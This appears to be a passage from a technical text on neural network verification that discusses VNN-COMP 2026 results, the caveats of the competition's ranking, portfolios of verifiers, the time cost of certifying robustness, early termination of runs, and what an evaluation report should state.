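VNN-COMP is the main public comparison of verifiers. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The time limits averaged 141 seconds.

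The organisers ran all the tools on rented Amazon machines. Each team chose one of three machines of equal cost. Ten tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors and an A10G GPU, and three used one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. Nobody chose the third, which had an older GPU.

A tool received 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample it found within the time limit, regardless of speed. It received no points for "unknown" and lost 150 for an incorrect answer, so guessing raised its expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses were likely to be right. The organisers then scaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100, making the highest possible total 2,400.

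The table shows the first five places and SuperSimple, which came ninth.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 (93.8%) | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 (92.1%) | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 (79.4%) | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 (78.2%) | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 (59.0%) | 1,028 | 963 |
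| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 (46.0%) | 544 | 1,007 |

Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple to find out how well simple methods perform. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the instance. Without a GPU, it solved about half as many instances as the winner, though it gave 14 incorrect answers. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN and 27% as many proofs. Excluding safeNLP, which supplied most of SuperSimple's counterexamples, the figures were 66% and 24%.

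SuperSimple proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks, but this is little evidence against linear bounds in general, because the proposers had removed the images that plain CROWN could prove. On MalBeWare, a set of malware classifiers, it solved 149 of 150 instances, one fewer than the winner. An engineer with similar networks would gain almost nothing from a more elaborate verifier, and running SuperSimple first is a quick way to check whether a simple one is enough.

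Vibecheck, which came second, is largely the work of an AI coding agent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, such as zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and tuned linear bounds, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that they call "maybe new". Their older verifier nnenum came eleventh, but it doesn't use a GPU and took part in only 13 benchmarks.

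This suggests that experts no longer need a large team or years of work to build a competitive verifier. Published algorithms and past benchmarks probably helped, because an agent can use them to test its code automatically. A high score is weaker evidence that such a tool will work well on networks unlike those in the competition.

### What the ranking doesn't tell a user

The organisers make each benchmark worth 100 points in the total score, whether it has 12 instances, like a set of safety certificates for control systems, or 1,080, like safeNLP. One of those control-system instances therefore counts as much as 90 safeNLP instances. A tool's score also depends on its competitors. α,β-CROWN finished 56 points below the maximum, and 38.5 of those points were lost on the vision transformers because another tool, ACT, reported more proofs there.

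The total score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24. Anyone can propose a benchmark, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but an engineer should look at the results for networks most like their own instead of the total score. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, for example, the first three tools all solved every instance, so the choice between them could depend on licences or ease of use. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights, only those three solved any of the 45 instances, and PyRAT solved one.

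Developers also choose the settings for their own tools. In 2025 they had to choose them before the final test sets became public, so they could adapt a tool to a type of network but not to particular test images. NNV's developers use a different approach for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning. The α,β-CROWN team keeps the competition version in a separate repository and asks other users to download the main version. A new user may therefore get noticeably worse results than a tool's developers got in the competition.

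*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) tested eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using about 16 years of processor time and one year of GPU time. It found that no verifier was best on every type of instance. The table shows results from an earlier version of the study, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification* (2023), which ran five verifiers with their default settings on 100 images per network, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.012 (about 3/255).

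| Networks | Instances | Solved by at least one tool | Solved by all suitable tools | Suitable tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, MNIST | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 | 5 |
| ReLU, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 972 | 0 | 5 |
| Sigmoid, MNIST | 600 | 581 | 0 | 2 |
| Tanh, MNIST | 600 | 556 | 556 | 1 |
| ReLU with max pooling, MNIST | 400 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| All other types, CIFAR-10 | 1,300 | 0 | 0 | 1 or 2 |

One weak tool is enough to make the fourth column small, so these figures alone don't show that the tools have different strengths. Comparing two tools gives better evidence. Neurify and Verinet both did well on the CIFAR-10 networks, but each solved many instances that the other missed.

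These tools are old, and the best current verifier may dominate more. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved at least as many instances as any other tool on 22 of the 24 benchmarks. But its developers had tuned it, and the totals don't show whether other tools solved instances that it missed.

König and colleagues measure what a tool adds to a set of others by its marginal contribution, the number of instances that only this tool solves. Suppose tool A solves 80 of 100 instances, tool B solves 78 of those 80, and tool C solves 30, including 15 that neither A nor B solves. B ranks second by instances solved, but someone who already has A would solve no more instances by adding B and 15 more by adding C.

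The marginal contributions are 2 for A, 0 for B and 15 for C, which makes B look worthless although it is nearly as good as A. The study therefore also computes the Shapley value, the average number of instances a tool adds over all the orders in which the tools could join the set. This amounts to splitting one point for each solved instance equally among the tools that solve it. If A and B also solve the 15 easier instances that C solves, the Shapley values are 38.5 for A, 36.5 for B and 20 for C.

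A user can benefit from such differences by running a portfolio of several verifiers in parallel and stopping when one settles the instance. Every verifier in the portfolio must be sound, since a false proof from any of them would end the search with a wrong answer.

Whether a CPU or GPU verifier is faster also depends on how many instances there are to verify. A GPU verifier usually occupies the whole GPU for one instance, while a CPU can work on one instance per core. Suppose a CPU tool needs 10 minutes per instance on one core and a GPU tool needs 20 seconds. The GPU tool is 30 times as fast on a single instance, but it finishes only 180 instances an hour, while the CPU tool finishes 384 on 64 cores if there is enough memory.

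Most verifiers have dozens of settings, so tuning them by hand takes expertise. *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN* (Kaulen and Hoos, 2026) examines using a program to search for good settings instead. In a 2024 conference talk, König and colleagues called automatic configuration and portfolios key to the next generation of verifiers.

Tuning a verifier is less risky than tuning a network on its test set. If the verifier is sound with every setting, a proof is valid no matter how many settings the user tried first. But the reported running time should include the time spent trying settings, and a fair comparison needs equal tuning effort for every tool.

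### What certainty costs

The results Kaulen contributed to the 2026 competition show how long complete verification can take. He trained six image classifiers for provable robustness and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is the seven-layer convolutional network from the section on bound propagation, and the wide version has more units per layer. The last two columns are calculated from the time-outs, assuming that the network correctly classifies the unperturbed version of every image on which α,β-CROWN timed out.

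| Network and ε | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy | Time-outs | Highest possible robust accuracy | Time used by time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 | 72.62% | 183 h |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 | 74.61% | 398 h |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 | 36.83% | 37 h |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 | 35.92% | 37 h |
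| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 | 30.17% | 66 h |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 | 32.36% | 111 h |

For the wide network at 2/255, 14.33% of the images timed out, so its robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. Those 1,433 time-outs took 1,433,000 seconds, or about 398 hours.

The wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points below that of the ordinary CNN-7. But the ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust and simply harder to verify. At 8/255 the ranges are much narrower, at only 1.3 points wide.

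Kaulen used these six networks to build a competition benchmark of 60 instances, chosen to include many that had taken more than 100 seconds or had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples and proved nothing. The gaps between tools are much larger on these hard instances than in the overall totals.

### Choosing a limit and stopping early

A longer time limit is worthwhile only if it could change a decision. If a customer requires 60% robust accuracy at 2/255, the wide network already meets the requirement. If the customer requires 75%, the counterexamples already rule the network out. Only a requirement between 60.28% and 74.61% would justify further runs.

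Those runs may take a long time. If doubling the limit to 2,000 seconds settled 5% of the time-outs, or 72 images, the range would narrow by only 0.7 points. The extra computation would take about 390 hours, or more than five hours for each settled image.

Testing fewer images saves much more time. With 1,000 randomly chosen images instead of 10,000, the expected time spent on time-outs falls from 398 hours to 40. The sampling error on the certified accuracy rises from about 1 point to about 3, which is still small compared with the 14-point range that the time-outs leave.

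Another way to save time is to stop runs that are unlikely to finish. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) propose this in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-Based Neural Network Verification*. Their program predicts during a run whether it will finish within the time limit. A branch-and-bound run provides plenty of evidence for this. For example, if the lowest bound among the open subproblems is −0.8 after 100 seconds and has risen by only 0.01 in the last minute, reaching zero at that rate would take 80 more minutes. In practice it would probably take longer, because the search tree keeps growing.

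A rule that recognised 90% of the wide network's time-outs after 100 seconds would save about 322 of the 398 hours. If it also stopped 50 runs that would have ended in proofs, certified accuracy would fall by half a percentage point, to 59.78%. Stopping too early only turns a possible answer into "unknown", so it cannot create a false proof. However, early stopping can affect a comparison between networks if the rule works better on one than on the other.

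### What to report

A reader can interpret a certified accuracy only if the evaluator also reports how they obtained it. The following checklist covers what another person would need to repeat the evaluation.

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Shape, radius, units and valid input range | Dividing the pixel values by a constant changes what a given ε allows |
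| Test inputs | Their number and how the evaluator chose them | Removing easy or hard inputs changes every percentage |
| Clean accuracy | Share of unaltered inputs classified correctly | Robust accuracy can't exceed it |
| Results | Verified, falsified and unknown shares of all inputs | One figure hides how much remains open |
| Attack | Method, steps and restarts | A weak attack leaves more inputs unknown |
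| Time | Limit per input, total time and any early stopping | A slower tool may only need a longer limit |
| Hardware | Processor, GPU, memory and number of parallel runs | The same limit allows more work on a faster machine |
| Numerical precision | Number format in the network and the verifier, and any allowance for rounding | Rounding can change the sign of a margin near zero |
| Software | Tool version, settings and the program that runs the network | Competition and public versions can differ |

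For the wide CNN-7, the result would read: of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255, the verifier proved 60.28% robust, found counterexamples for 10.76% and reached the limit of 1,000 seconds on 14.33%. The network misclassified the other 14.63% without any perturbation. (This again assumes that it classified all the time-outs correctly before the perturbation.)

The choice of test inputs is easy to overlook. For example, α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the instances in the vision transformer benchmark, but that figure is not the certified accuracy of those networks, because the benchmark's proposers had filtered the images.

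The precision and the software belong in the report because a proof about exact numbers may not hold for the program a device runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing neural network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the software that implements a network. It presents 912 test problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, to find out whether general software verifiers can. Among the competition's tools, PyRAT accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on a processor, and α,β-CROWN lets users choose between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

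ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks. It does not set a minimum radius or certified accuracy.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Their instructions for use must state the accuracy level and how it was measured. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples. The article doesn't require a formal proof or set an acceptable ε, so providers still have to justify the perturbation set and the method.
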